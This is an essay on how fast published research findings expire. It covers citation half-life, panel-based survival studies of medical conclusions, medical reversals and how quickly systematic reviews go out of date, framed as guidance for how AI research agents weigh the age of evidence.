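# How fast research findings expire, and how AI research agents should weigh the age of evidence

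## What it means for a fact to expire

A research finding expires when a careful reader no longer has good reason to rely on it. The half-life of knowledge, or half-life of facts, is the time it takes for half of the findings in a field to expire. Librarians and physicians have estimated half-lives since the middle of the twentieth century, but they have not all counted the same thing. The question now also concerns people who build AI research agents, which search for sources, read them and write a synthesis with little human help. These agents have to judge which of the findings they retrieve still hold.

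In ANCA-associated vasculitis, the immune system attacks small blood vessels. Many rheumatologists used to treat the worst cases with plasma exchange, in which a machine removes the liquid part of the patient's blood and replaces it. Then a trial called PEXIVAS found that the treatment did not benefit these patients. *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, a column in The Rheumatologist, describes how specialists reacted. Some wondered whether the trial's patients were sick enough or began treatment soon enough, and the column does not rule out either possibility.

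A research agent with a question about this treatment will find confident claims written both before and after the trial. Trusting the newer claim works only if it rests on newer evidence, and a textbook reprinted last year may contain advice written before PEXIVAS. The agent also has to decide what to do with the older advice. It should drop the advice if plasma exchange never worked, but narrow it if the treatment works for a few patients whom the trial missed.

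### Five ways a claim can expire

Some claims were false from the start. Biologists taught for decades that a human cell contains 48 chromosomes, but it has always contained 46. *There Are No Eternal Facts*, Gardner's profile of the applied mathematician Samuel Arbesman, uses this as an example of a fact with an expiration date, although only the belief about the number changed.

Other claims stay true but stop being useful. A sound trial may show that one drug works better than another, but doctors may have since stopped prescribing both. An agent can report the result accurately, but the result would be a poor answer for a patient asking what to take.

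Better evidence can also change an estimate. Suppose a small trial finds that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 30 percent and a much larger one finds 10 percent. It is still right to say that the drug lowers the risk, but the 30 percent figure is wrong, and a decision about cost or side effects may depend on how much the drug lowers the risk.

Other claims were correct until the world changed. In *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*, the economist Machlup (1962) gave the example of telephone dialing. Callers dialed the first three letters of an exchange in London and the first two in New York, which Machlup expected to be out of date within a few years. Pluto, which Gardner also mentions, fits this category less neatly because astronomers changed the definition of a planet while Pluto itself stayed the same.

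Finally, a journal may retract the source, meaning it withdraws the article because of serious error or misconduct. This removes one piece of evidence for a claim, which may have plenty of other support or none.

A "half-life" combines several of these. In the best-known medical study, according to Clough's *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, a panel of experts rated each published conclusion as still true, still true but obsolete, or false. The half-life of truth is the time after which such a panel would rate half of a set of published conclusions false or obsolete. *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues, 2002) put it at 45 years for research on liver disease. This does not mean that half of the conclusions are wrong after 45 years, because the count includes conclusions that are true but obsolete. It includes a revised estimate only if the panel thinks the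 revision is big enough to make the conclusion false. A change in the world would probably show up as obsolescence, and none of the three ratings records a retraction.

The count also dates a failure from when the error is discovered. A survival study would list the claim about 48 chromosomes as standing until someone corrected it, even though it had always been false. These studies track whether a claim is accepted, which is close to how Arbesman uses the word "fact". The Marginalian's *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012) quotes his definition as "a bit of knowledge that we know", which does not require a fact to be true.

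### Citation half-life, and where the phrase came from

Librarians used the term "half-life" for literature before anyone applied it to the truth of findings. Helmrich and Leppelmeier (2020), in *Sinkt die Halbwertszeit von Wissen?*, a paper from Germany's federal institute for vocational training, trace it to a 1944 study of library holdings by Gosnell, who wrote of a "half-time". Most people cite *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures* (Burton and Kebler, 1960). Burton, a librarian, and Kebler, a physicist, compared the obsolescence of scientific literature with radioactive decay, hoping to help libraries plan their collections.

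In citation studies, the half-life of a literature measures use and doesn't test whether the articles are right. *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature* (Line, 1970) explains it as the period during which half of the currently active literature was published. For example, if half of the articles that researchers cite this year are less than five years old, the citation half-life is five years.

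In *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence*, Száva-Kováts (2002) went back to Burton and Kebler's original paper and found that they had neither coined the term "half-life" nor borrowed it from physics. They argued that literature and radioactive material age in essentially different ways, and they granted the idea only "some validity". A year after that paper, Burton proposed "median age" instead. Unfortunately, the name did not catch on. It would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

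Even as a measure of use, the citation half-life is flawed because it depends on how fast a field grows. If a field's yearly output has long doubled every ten years, half of its articles are less than ten years old. If researchers cite those articles at random, half of the citations go to the last ten years, and the half-life is ten years even though an old article is as likely to be cited as a new one. For this reason, *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* rejects the half-life unless the analyst corrects for growth. According to *The Aging of Scientific Literature*, the rate of aging also depends on a journal's role, with journals that serve as archives aging slowly and those that support a research front aging quickly. Line warned that results varied too much between studies to rank subjects by how fast they age.

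Researchers still confuse how much a document is used with whether it is correct. *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons for updating guidelines every three years. One is a relevant study that recommended reassessing guidelines that often. The other is Burton's estimate that a document in biology and medicine has a half-life of three years. That half-life doesn't show when a guideline needs updating, because doctors can stop citing a guideline whose advice is still good or keep citing one whose advice is harmful.

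By the early 1960s, the term "half-life" was being applied to people's knowledge as well as to documents. Time magazine reported an estimate that new engineering graduates had a professional "half life" of about ten years, so that half of what they knew would be obsolete in 1973. Later writers, including The Rheumatologist, credit Machlup's 1962 book with coining "the half-life of knowledge". This seems doubtful, because the book's index has no entry for the term, and Helmrich and Leppelmeier cite Machlup as an early critic of applying findings about library use to knowledge in general.

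In his book, Machlup criticized a popular saying that knowledge had doubled every fifty years in the eighteenth century and was now doubling in less than ten. He supposed that whoever started it had been counting library books. But when a printed statement turns out to be false, the library buys the book with the correction and keeps the old one, so its collection grows even though the accepted body of knowledge has only replaced one statement with another. The web works in much the same way, so a research agent often finds a claim and its replacement side by side.

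Arbesman's book *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012) popularized the phrase. In Gardner's account, its central argument is that nobody can predict which fact will be overturned next, but one can calculate how quickly a field as a whole loses its facts. Similarly, nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, but half the atoms in a large block will decay in 704 million years. Gardner gives half-lives of about 13 years for a physics textbook and a little over nine for an economics textbook.

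Helmrich and Leppelmeier object that Arbesman derived such figures from how long researchers keep citing papers, which would make them the same as library half-lives. They also trace a much-copied chart, in which knowledge of information technology loses half its value in under two years, to a 1993 training guide from Mauritius that has no data behind it. An earlier researcher named Möller had already found this source. They conclude that the half-life of knowledge has no empirical basis. That seems fair for the chart and for the common claim that half-lives keep shrinking, but it is too strong for medicine, where panels have judged the conclusions themselves.

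### Survival curves and the half-life formula

Researchers who follow claims over time borrow their methods from studies of patients. Six invented claims, observed until the end of 2025, show how these methods work.

| Claim | Published | Status at the end of 2025 | Years under observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1995 | Overturned in 2000 | 5 |
| B | 2015 | Still standing | 10 |
| C | 1990 | Obsolete since 2005 | 15 |
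| D | 2005 | Still standing | 20 |
| E | 1985 | Overturned in 2010 | 25 |
| F | 1985 | Still standing | 40 |

A survival curve shows the share of claims that have not failed by each age. It starts at 100 percent and falls to 83 percent at age 5, when one of six claims fails. Only four claims can be counted at age 15, because A has already failed and B is only ten years old. One of the four fails, so the curve drops by a quarter, to about 63 percent. At age 25 one of the remaining two fails, and the curve drops to 31 percent. The half-life is 25 years because the curve first falls below 50 percent at that age.

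The hazard is the rate at which claims that have lasted to a given age fail at that age. At age 15 it was one in four. Claims B, D and F are censored, meaning they had not failed when observation stopped. They count as standing for as long as anyone observed them and then leave the calculation. Counting only the three failures would give a typical lifetime of 15 years, which is too short, while assuming that B, D and F will stand forever would make the estimate too long. The last drop in the curve depends on only two claims, so one more old claim could have moved the half-life by years.

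If the hazard is the same at every age, the whole curve follows from one number:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

S(t) is the share of claims that still hold at age t, and h is the half-life. With a half-life of 45 years, 86 percent of claims survive ten years and 25 percent survive ninety. By the same formula, a citation half-life of five years, which Helmrich and Leppelmeier report for the natural sciences, means that use falls by about 13 percent a year. Kuchment (2012), in *The Half-Life of Facts*, a short notice of Arbesman's book, repeats what many medical schools tell their students, that half of what they learn will be wrong within five years. At that rate, about one claim in 500 would still hold after 45 years, compared with one in two under the liver estimate.

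The formula assumes a constant hazard. This holds for uranium, because an old atom is no more likely to decay in the coming year than a new one. A claim's risk of being overturned may well be highest early on, when other researchers first try to repeat the result, or the claim may go untested for decades until a large trial. Even the use of library material, where the formula has been tested longest, follows it only approximately.

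Under a constant hazard, a forty-year-old claim and a two-year-old claim are equally likely to still hold if experts confirmed both last year. The risk that a claim has expired depends on the time since someone last checked it. An agent that knows of no check can use the claim's age instead.

### Three dates, and where an agent meets them

A source's age can be counted from its publication date or its evidence date. Search engines show the publication date. The evidence date is the date up to which the source's data or literature search runs, and it can be much earlier. Zheng and colleagues published their study of Chinese guidelines in July 2012, but it covers guidelines from 1997 to 2007, and they did their search in 2008, a delay they list among the study's limitations. They found that only 11 of 143 guidelines had ever been updated. An agent that reports this as the position in 2012 is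 using evidence that was already several years old.

A question's as-of date is the date for which the answer has to be correct, usually today. But a lawyer who asks whether a doctor followed accepted practice in the year before the PEXIVAS results came out needs that year's advice, and would get the wrong answer from the newest page.

A research agent deals with age at every step. It first has to settle the as-of date for the user's question, which users often leave unstated. It then writes search queries, and if it adds a year or asks only for recent results, it excludes older work before reading any of it. Human researchers also limit searches by date. *Are you gonna publish that?*, a study of how many psychology dissertations reach a journal, used a seven-year search window partly because of estimates that half of psychological knowledge goes out of date in seven to nine years. The search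 engine returns a ranked list, sometimes using a decay score, a number that falls as a document gets older. The agent chooses a few results to open, often based on little more than a title and a publication date, and as it reads it should note the evidence date behind each claim. When two claims conflict, it has to decide how much their ages should count relative to the size and quality of the studies. It may search again for a retraction or a later trial. Then it writes the answer, with or without the dates that would let a reader check its judgment. The text that the agent's language model learned from also ends at some date, so the model can put an older version of a claim into the answer without a source.

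## Measured survival of published medical conclusions

Poynard and colleagues arrived at the 45-year half-life for research on liver disease while testing their hypothesis that the conclusions of better-designed studies last longer. They collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults from articles published between 1945 and 1999, and in 2000 they asked liver specialists which ones still held. The specialists rated 285 true (60 percent), 91 obsolete (19 percent) and 98 false (21 percent).

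### How the panel reached its verdicts

*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) describes the original study's sample. The researchers divided the 55 years into 11 periods and took 20 non-randomized studies from each, half from The Lancet and half from Gastroenterology. They also wanted 20 randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, from each period, but found only four from the earliest. The final collection held 220 non-randomized studies, 170 randomized trials and 84 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials.

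From each abstract, the researchers copied the one conclusion that best summarized the findings, changing only outdated terms and redundant words. Six hospital liver specialists, aged 31 to 65, rated the conclusions in random order without knowing when or where each was published, who wrote it or what kind of study it came from. The specialists could probably still guess the decade of some treatments, and they had to judge each conclusion from a single sentence, without details of the doses or patients.

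A conclusion counted as true if at least three of the six panel members judged it true, and as obsolete if at least three judged it obsolete. All other conclusions counted as false. The panel split evenly nine times over whether a conclusion was true and 26 times over whether one was obsolete. Counting the nine ties as not true would lower the share of true conclusions from 60 to 58 percent, so the tie rule favors survival only slightly.

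The 45-year half-life is compatible with the much shorter median of 5.5 years before a systematic review needs updating, partly because a revised effect size would often leave the panel's verdict the same.

### Half-lives in surgery

The Rheumatologist describes an earlier study of surgery that also found a half-life of 45 years. In 1997 Hall and Platell reviewed abstracts from a surgical journal, dating from 1935 to 1994, and estimated that the literature loses 0.75 percent of its truth each year. If every conclusion were true when new, a loss of 0.75 percentage points a year would still leave 66 percent true after 45 years, and compounding the loss would stretch the half-life to 92 years. A straight line that falls at this rate and reaches 50 percent after 45 years has to start at about 84 percent, which means about one in six conclusions would have failed the review when they were new.

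The starting point matters even more in a similar British study. James, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Half-life of surgical truth in general surgery*, took the first 15 general surgery articles at five-year intervals from the British Journal of Surgery, beginning in 1913. Fifteen senior surgeons judged 293 conclusions true or false, and marked only 47 percent true. The researchers fitted a line that fell by just 0.25 percentage points a year, and they reported a half-life of 200 years, the time such a line takes to fall by 50 points. That figure makes little sense when fewer than half of the conclusions hold after little more than a century. The slope is shallow because the surgeons rejected many recent conclusions as well as old ones. A line with that slope and average implies that they accepted only about 60 percent of the newest.

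The surgeons also differed widely, with each accepting between 36 and 64 percent of the conclusions, so a half-life can depend heavily on who sits on the panel. Some of their disagreement may come from having to call each conclusion true or false, even when it was partly right. In *Duration of knowledge in general thoracic surgery*, six surgeons instead scored 360 conclusions from 1965 to 1997 on a five-point scale. Given how much depends on the raters and the scale, the match between the liver study and Hall and Platell's figure could easily be a coincidence.

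### Dating the failures

The liver specialists' ratings could show that a conclusion from 1950 was false in 2000, but not when it had become false. The original analysis dated every failure to 2000, so it would have counted this conclusion as surviving for 50 years even if a trial had overturned it in 1955.

Dating failures to the year of the rating can make conclusions seem to decay with age when they don't. Suppose that 40 percent of conclusions fail within a year of publication and the rest never fail. The articles come in equal numbers from each of 55 years, and a panel rates them all at the end. The correct survival curve drops to 60 percent within a year and stays there, so it has no half-life. If an analyst instead dates every failure to the year of the rating, the curve falls to 84 percent at 20 years, 60 percent at 40, and half at about 45. The real study had more articles from the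 later years, and the same calculation with its publication dates gives a half-life of roughly 40 years. The original result therefore can't show on its own that conclusions decay with age.

In the 2010 paper, Poynard and colleagues accepted a published criticism on this point and estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. The half-life was still 45 years, but survival at 50 years rose from 26 percent, the figure Clough gives for the original analysis, to about 48 percent, the average of the figures for the two halves of the sample. The original analysis had dated failures too late, at ages that few articles had reached, where each failure lowers the curve by a large step.

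### Meta-analyses and negative results

The 2002 results by study type surprised the researchers. Only 57 percent of conclusions from meta-analyses survived for 20 years, compared with 85 percent for randomized trials and 87 percent for non-randomized studies. High-quality studies did no better than low-quality ones. A research agent that took these figures at face value would trust a meta-analysis of several trials less than a single non-randomized study.

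However, all 84 meta-analyses date from 1980 or later, so hardly any had reached the age of 20 when the panel met. Dating every failure to the final year distorted the comparison further. Suppose that a fifth of the conclusions in each of two groups have failed, and that one group is spread evenly over the last 20 years and the other over the last 55. With failures dated this way, estimated survival at 20 years is 47 percent for the younger group and 91 percent for the older one. In the corrected analysis, survival at 25 years was 87 percent for meta-analyses, 92 percent for trials and 87 percent for non-randomized studies, so the poor record of meta-analyses was probably an artefact.

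Negative conclusions, such as a finding that a drug has no effect, lasted longer in both analyses. In the 2002 analysis, 68 percent of the negative conclusions from trials survived for 50 years, compared with 14 percent of the positive ones. In the corrected analysis, which included every kind of study, the figures were 72 and 40 percent. Poynard and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that many positive findings are false to begin with, so a negative finding is more likely to be right.

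They also rule out obsolescence as an explanation for the advantage of negative conclusions, but it seems to play a large part, since the panel rated 25 percent of positive conclusions obsolete and only 2 percent of negative ones. A better drug can make an effective treatment obsolete, but it doesn't change the finding that some other treatment never worked.

### Five changes in nine years

The 2010 paper mainly aimed to test whether conclusions last longer when the first author has a high h-index, a citation-based measure of a researcher's output. It found no clear effect. For this test, the researchers updated the ratings in 2009, which gives a rare chance to check a half-life against later outcomes.

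One of the six original specialists had retired and two had moved away, so the remaining three worked with two new members. They changed five of the 474 verdicts. Three conclusions rated true in 2000 lost that rating and two rated false or obsolete gained it, so the number rated true fell from 285 to 284.

With a constant half-life of 45 years, 87 percent of conclusions (0.5^(9/45)) should survive another nine years, so about 37 of the 285 should have failed. Only three did, a rate that would give a half-life of nearly 600 years. Chance cannot explain so large a gap, and neither can a failure rate that rises with age, which would predict roughly as many losses as a constant one.

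The panel's procedure probably explains much of it. The researchers asked the specialists to modify the earlier conclusions if necessary, and each verdict stood unless at least three of the five voted to change it. The two new members therefore needed the support of at least one original member to change anything. People asked to revise an existing answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A new panel that rated all 474 conclusions without seeing the old verdicts would have been a much better test.

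Still, anchoring may not be the only explanation. If some conclusions fail early while others are close to permanent, those still true in 2000 would mostly be durable, and few would fail in the next nine years. The re-rating can't separate this explanation from anchoring, but it does give a reason to doubt that the 45-year figure predicts how fast currently accepted conclusions will fail.

### The shape of the curve

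The corrected curve does not follow the half-life formula either. Survival was 85 percent at 20 years and 52 percent at 40, whereas a constant hazard with a half-life of 45 years would give 73 and 54 percent. The conclusions therefore failed more slowly than expected in the first 20 years and faster in the next 20.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, allows the hazard to change with age:

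S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises with age when k is above 1, and falls with age when k is below 1. Two points on the curve are enough to find k. The negative natural logarithm of survival is 0.163 at 20 years and 0.654 at 40 years, 4.02 times as large. Under the formula, doubling the age multiplies this number by 2^k, so k is almost exactly 2. The confidence intervals around the two survival figures allow values of k from about 1.6 to 2.7, all above 1.

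| Age of conclusion | Reported survival | Constant hazard, half-life 45 years | Weibull curve, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| 40 years | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| 50 years | about 48% | 46% | 36% |

With k at 2, the hazard is proportional to age. A ten-year-old conclusion would have a 0.8 percent chance of failing in the next year, and a forty-year-old one a 3.3 percent chance. This could happen if most conclusions fail because new drugs and tests replace the ones that a study examined. Age would then matter to a research agent even for claims that experts had recently confirmed.

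At 50 years, though, the Weibull curve is 12 points too low. It also puts the half-life at 41 years instead of 45. If the reported figures are right, the hazard rises until about 40 years and then falls sharply.

The rising hazard could also be an artifact of the method. The researchers had to estimate when each conclusion failed, and a landmark trial is easier to remember than the earlier doubts that led to it. Dating failures to landmark trials makes conclusions look safer than they are when young and riskier when old. The oldest member of the original panel was 65 in 2000, so nobody on it had practiced in the 1940s.

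The curve also mixes the age of a conclusion with the era it came from. By 2009, no article from 1980 or later was more than 29 years old, so the part of the curve beyond 30 years comes entirely from earlier research. If those earlier conclusions were weaker from the start, the hazard would seem to rise with age even if it was constant within each era. Only 10 percent of the articles from before 1980 met the study's threshold for high quality, compared with 43 percent of the later ones. However, quality did not predict survival in this study.

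The 2010 paper also has inconsistent survival figures. It reports 85 percent survival at 20 years for the whole collection, but 87 percent or more at 25 years for each of the three kinds of study in it. Together, these figures imply that overall survival rose between years 20 and 25, which is impossible. Another passage reports about 60 percent survival at 25 years for articles outside the group with the most-cited authors. Some of these figures may come from the corrected failure dates and others from the original ones. The Weibull shape depends on just two of them, so it is weak evidence that the risk to a conclusion grows with age.

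### Highly cited studies

Comparing a study with later research on the same question avoids relying on a panel's memory. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) did this for 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures. The studies were published between 1990 and 2003, and each had been cited more than 1,000 times. Forty-five claimed that the treatment worked. Ioannidis searched for later studies of similar or larger size, or with better controls.

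Later research contradicted seven of the 45 claims (16 percent). For instance, a study that followed nurses over time found 44 percent fewer cases of coronary disease among women who took hormones after menopause. A large randomized trial then found that a hormone combination raised the risk by 29 percent. Another seven claims were too strong, usually because later studies found that the benefit was at most half as large or was short-lived. Later studies replicated 20 claims (44 percent), and the remaining 11 (24 percent) went largely unchallenged.

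Study design made a clear difference here, unlike in the liver study. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from non-randomized studies, but only nine of the 39 from randomized trials. However, six studies is a very small sample, and Ioannidis suggests that famous non-randomized studies are more likely to be challenged than ordinary ones. The randomized trials whose claims were contradicted or weakened were much smaller than the others, with a median of 624 patients compared with 2,165.

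A rate of decay based on all 45 claims would partly measure how often researchers test earlier claims, because 11 of the 45 had not faced a comparable study. About a third of all the claims had run into trouble within 14 years. Among the 34 that had faced a comparable study, 14 had run into trouble, or 41 percent.

Later research contradicted or weakened eight of the 23 trials published from 1990 to 1995, compared with one of the 16 newer trials. The older trials had been open to challenge for longer, but the newer ones may also have been better. To separate these effects, an analyst would need the date on which each claim failed and would have to treat claims that had not yet failed as censored.

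### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a randomized trial finds that a treatment or test doctors already use is no better than an older or lesser standard of care. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials of medical practices published in JAMA and The Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017.

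One of these trials tested thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. Clots occurred in 10 percent of the patients who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who did not, and the stockings caused more harm, mostly to the skin. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and the researchers found no review for the remaining 78, so some of these practices may still work.

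The 396 reversals make up 13 percent of the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24 percent were reversals. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) cites a higher figure from a single journal, where 40 percent of the articles that re-examined an established practice between 2001 and 2010 found evidence against it.

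These percentages cover only practices tested in published trials, so they don't measure the share of all medical practices that fail, either overall or each year. Researchers have more reason to test the practices they doubt, and journals choose which trials to publish. Nobody counted the established practices that went untested over the same period, so a hazard can't be calculated.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in 1,542 cancer trials and looked up how long doctors had been using each reversed practice. It typically took nine years (the median) to expose a cancer practice that did not work, with a range from one to 50. This is not a half-life, because it leaves out every practice that had not failed. The trials tested 495 established practices, and about 87 percent of those tests did not end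 in a reversal. An agent should still be wary of treatments that have been in use for a few years without a randomized trial.

### Fruit-fly immunity

Outside medicine, the ReproSci project has checked the claims of almost an entire field of biology. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility* covers 1,006 claims about the immune system of the fruit fly Drosophila, from papers published between 1959 and 2011. The researchers mainly compared each claim with what other laboratories had since published, and ran experiments on some that nobody had followed up. They verified 61 percent of the claims, and 7 percent were directly challenged.

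The share of fly claims that were verified, 61 percent, is close to the 60 percent of liver conclusions that were still true. But the liver panel judged 21 percent of conclusions false, three times the share of fly claims that were directly challenged. The panel had to judge every conclusion, whereas about a third of the fly claims were neither verified nor directly challenged. Depending on how many of those are sound, between 7 and 39 percent of the fly claims would be wrong. ReproSci's *Fly immunity* also acknowledges that choosing and assessing claims can't be fully objective.

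These results don't give a half-life either, because they show how many claims held up when someone checked them but don't show when the others failed. They may also reflect error more than aging, since a correct description of how a fly fights infection doesn't become obsolete the way a treatment does.

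## How fast systematic reviews and guidelines go out of date

A systematic review finds and assesses all the research on one question by a stated method, and often includes a meta-analysis. A clinical guideline turns such evidence into recommendations for doctors. Both are usually safer sources for a research agent than a single study, but a review covers only the studies that existed at the time of its search. Estimates of how long a review or guideline stays current range from months to decades, depending on which event counts as making it out of date.

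### Signals that a review needs updating

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. The reviews dated from 1995 to 2005, and all had appeared in ACP Journal Club, a digest of research for practicing doctors. The researchers checked each review for an updating signal, meaning new evidence that met a stated threshold for revising it. New trials counted if they changed the size of a main effect by at least half, or changed whether it was statistically significant. New information about harm, or a caveat important enough to affect treatment, could also count.

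By the end of the study, 57 of the reviews had a signal that they needed updating. The median time from publication to the first signal was 5.5 years, with a confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.6 years. Twenty-three reviews had a signal within two years of publication, and 15 had one within a year. For seven, the signal had appeared before the review was published.

These figures suggest that a constant hazard is a tolerable approximation for the average review, apart from the seven that were out of date from the start. Of the 93 reviews without a signal at publication, about 9 percent got one in the first year. The rate was much the same in the second year, and then averaged about 12 percent a year until half of the reviews had a signal.

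How quickly reviews go out of date varies widely by subject. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular topics was 2.70, so a cardiovascular review without a signal was 2.7 times as likely to get one in the coming month as a review of the same age on another subject. If the other reviews had a half-life of six years and both hazards were constant, the cardiovascular reviews would have a half-life of just over two years. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.36 to 5.34, so the cardiovascular half-life could be anywhere from about one year to more than four.

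Heterogeneity, where the trials in a review disagree by more than chance would explain, had a hazard ratio of 2.15 (1.12 to 4.11). This makes sense, because an average of conflicting results depends heavily on which trials are in it. But no recorded feature of a review significantly predicted a signal within two years of publication, so these ratios help little in spotting the most urgent cases. The researchers also judged the signals without experts in each subject, who might have dismissed some and added others.

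### Counting from the search date

Only 11 percent of the reviews had a signal within two years of the search for studies, compared with 23 percent within two years of publication. Both figures cover the same reviews and signals but measure time from different dates. A typical review was indexed in ACP Journal Club 1.4 years after its final search, so two years after publication was usually more than three years after the search.

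The lower figure means that the evidence in a newly published review is already old, not that the reviews were safer than they seemed. Suppose one review came out in March 2025 with a search that ended in January 2022, and another came out in June 2023 with a search that ended in December 2022. An agent that sorts by publication date will prefer the 2025 review, although the 2023 review covers eleven more months of research. An agent should therefore measure a review's age from its search date, which is its evidence date.

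Agents can usually find the search date. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019) found a clearly reported search date in 93 percent of a set of reviews from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews and tries to keep them current. Publication dates can also make a review look older than its evidence. Cochrane never sent some updated versions to PubMed, the main index of medical articles, so a PubMed search that excludes older work can miss a review with recent evidence.

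### New evidence, a changed estimate and a changed conclusion

Cochrane reviews seem far more durable if they count as out of date only when their conclusion changes. Bastian and colleagues found a major change of conclusion in five (2.8 percent) of 177 reviews that Cochrane flagged as updated in 2003. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018) found a changed conclusion in eight of 204 updates (3.9 percent).

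Adding new evidence to a review may not change its estimate much, and even when the estimate changes, the conclusion may stay the same. In *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010) examined 101 updated Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. Seventy-six of the updates added trials. In 54 of these, the meta-analysis result changed, with the effect size shifting by a median of 18 percent. Ten results gained or lost statistical significance, but the conclusion changed in only two reviews.

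In five reviews, the estimate switched between benefit and harm, but the conclusion stayed the same. This can happen when an estimate is close to no effect and the reviewers rightly give little weight to its direction.

Shojania and colleagues counted a large enough change in the estimated effect as a signal that a review was out of date, even if the treatment still worked. An agent can therefore rely on an old review for longer when reporting whether a treatment works than when reporting how well it works.

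A change in the statistical significance of a review's main result is a poor guide to whether its conclusions have changed. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, compared the 1998 and 2002 versions of Cochrane reviews. Among the 119 reviews that had gained new studies and whose main result they could compare, that result changed between significant and non-significant in 11. Only four of those 11 reviews changed their conclusions. Another ten changed their conclusions although the significance of the main result stayed the same, mostly because of another outcome. An agent that relied on changes in the main result's significance would have missed ten of the 14 changed conclusions and wrongly flagged seven reviews.

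An update labelled "conclusions changed" can leave a review's main result much the same. *A multicomponent decision tool for prioritising the updating of systematic reviews* (Takwoingi, Hopewell and colleagues, 2013) describes a Cochrane review of ibuprofen for pain after surgery. The update added 37 studies and 5,595 participants, and Cochrane marked it "conclusions changed", although the main measure of pain relief had not changed significantly. The new material included how soon patients needed another painkiller and which forms of ibuprofen worked better.

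| Study of Cochrane updates | Reviews updated | Updates that added trials | Main result changed significance | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and colleagues | 254 | 137 | 11 of 119 | 23 (9%) |
| Jaidee and colleagues | 101 | 76 | 10 | 2 (2%) |
| Bastian and colleagues | 177 | Not reported | Not reported | 5 (3%) |
| Bashir and colleagues (2018) | 204 | 77 | Not reported | 8 (4%) |

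### Rates per update and over a review's life

The chance that a review's conclusion will ever change depends on how often the review is updated, as well as on the rate of change per update. Bastian and colleagues found that the reviews in the 2003 group had a median of three updates over 18 years. If each update had an independent 2.8 percent chance of changing the conclusion, about 8 percent of reviews' conclusions would change at least once in three updates. French and colleagues' 9 percent covers four years, during which a review could have had more than one update. If conclusions kept changing at that pace, about 35 percent would change within 18 years.

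With an update about every three years, a 2.8 percent chance that each update changes a review's conclusions implies that they have a half-life of about 73 years. The 2018 figures from Bashir and colleagues imply about 51 years, and those from French and colleagues about 29. All three estimates extrapolate far beyond the few years the researchers observed. The 73-year estimate also rests on only five changed conclusions, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 years to more than 200. The panel estimate of 45 years for liver research falls within this range, although it also counts obsolescence.

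Other research has found much higher rates of change. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2019), in *The risk of conclusion change in systematic review updates can be estimated*, reported a changed conclusion in 20 of 63 updates, or 32 percent. According to their conference abstract on what appear to be the same 63 pairs of reviews, *An empirically defined decision tree to predict systematic reviews at risk*, the rate is higher because they included only updates that added trials and defined a changed conclusion as a change in the significance of a primary outcome.

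Counting all updates, rather than only those that added trials, removes most of the gap. In their 2018 study, 38 percent of updates added trials, and 32 percent of that group is about 12 percent of all updates. The definition of a change also matters. Among updates that added trials, the main result changed significance in 13 percent of Jaidee and colleagues' reviews and 9 percent of those that French and colleagues could compare. Both rates are well below 32 percent, perhaps because a review with several primary outcomes has several chances to count as changed.

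A figure of 20 or 30 percent can therefore be reasonable for the chance of a change in significance when a review's question has attracted new trials, or for the chance of a change in conclusion over a decade or two. It is much too high for the chance that the next update of an ordinary Cochrane review will change its conclusion.

The gap between the share of reviews with a signal and the share whose conclusions change also shrinks when both are measured over the same period, but it remains large. If the median time to a signal is 5.5 years and the hazard is constant, about 31 percent of reviews would have a signal within three years of publication. Over about the same interval, only 3 or 4 percent of the Cochrane updates in the studies by Bastian and Bashir changed a conclusion. Some of this difference probably comes from which reviews were studied. ACP Journal Club may have favored questions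 that attract a lot of research, while most of the Cochrane updates in the 2018 study added no trials.

### Reviews that nobody updates

These rates come only from updated reviews. The 2018 study covered Cochrane reviews from 2010, and 57 percent of them had no published update with a new search by June 2017. French and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimate in either direction. Authors may update sooner when they know of a study that would change their conclusion, or they may delay because the update would take more work.

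In the 2018 study, reviews whose conclusions changed had waited a median of 48 months for their update, compared with 33 months for the others. This gives some support to the idea of delay and shows that a changed conclusion can go unreported for years. But only eight reviews changed their conclusions, and a longer wait also gives more time for evidence to accumulate, so the difference doesn't show that authors avoided the difficult cases.

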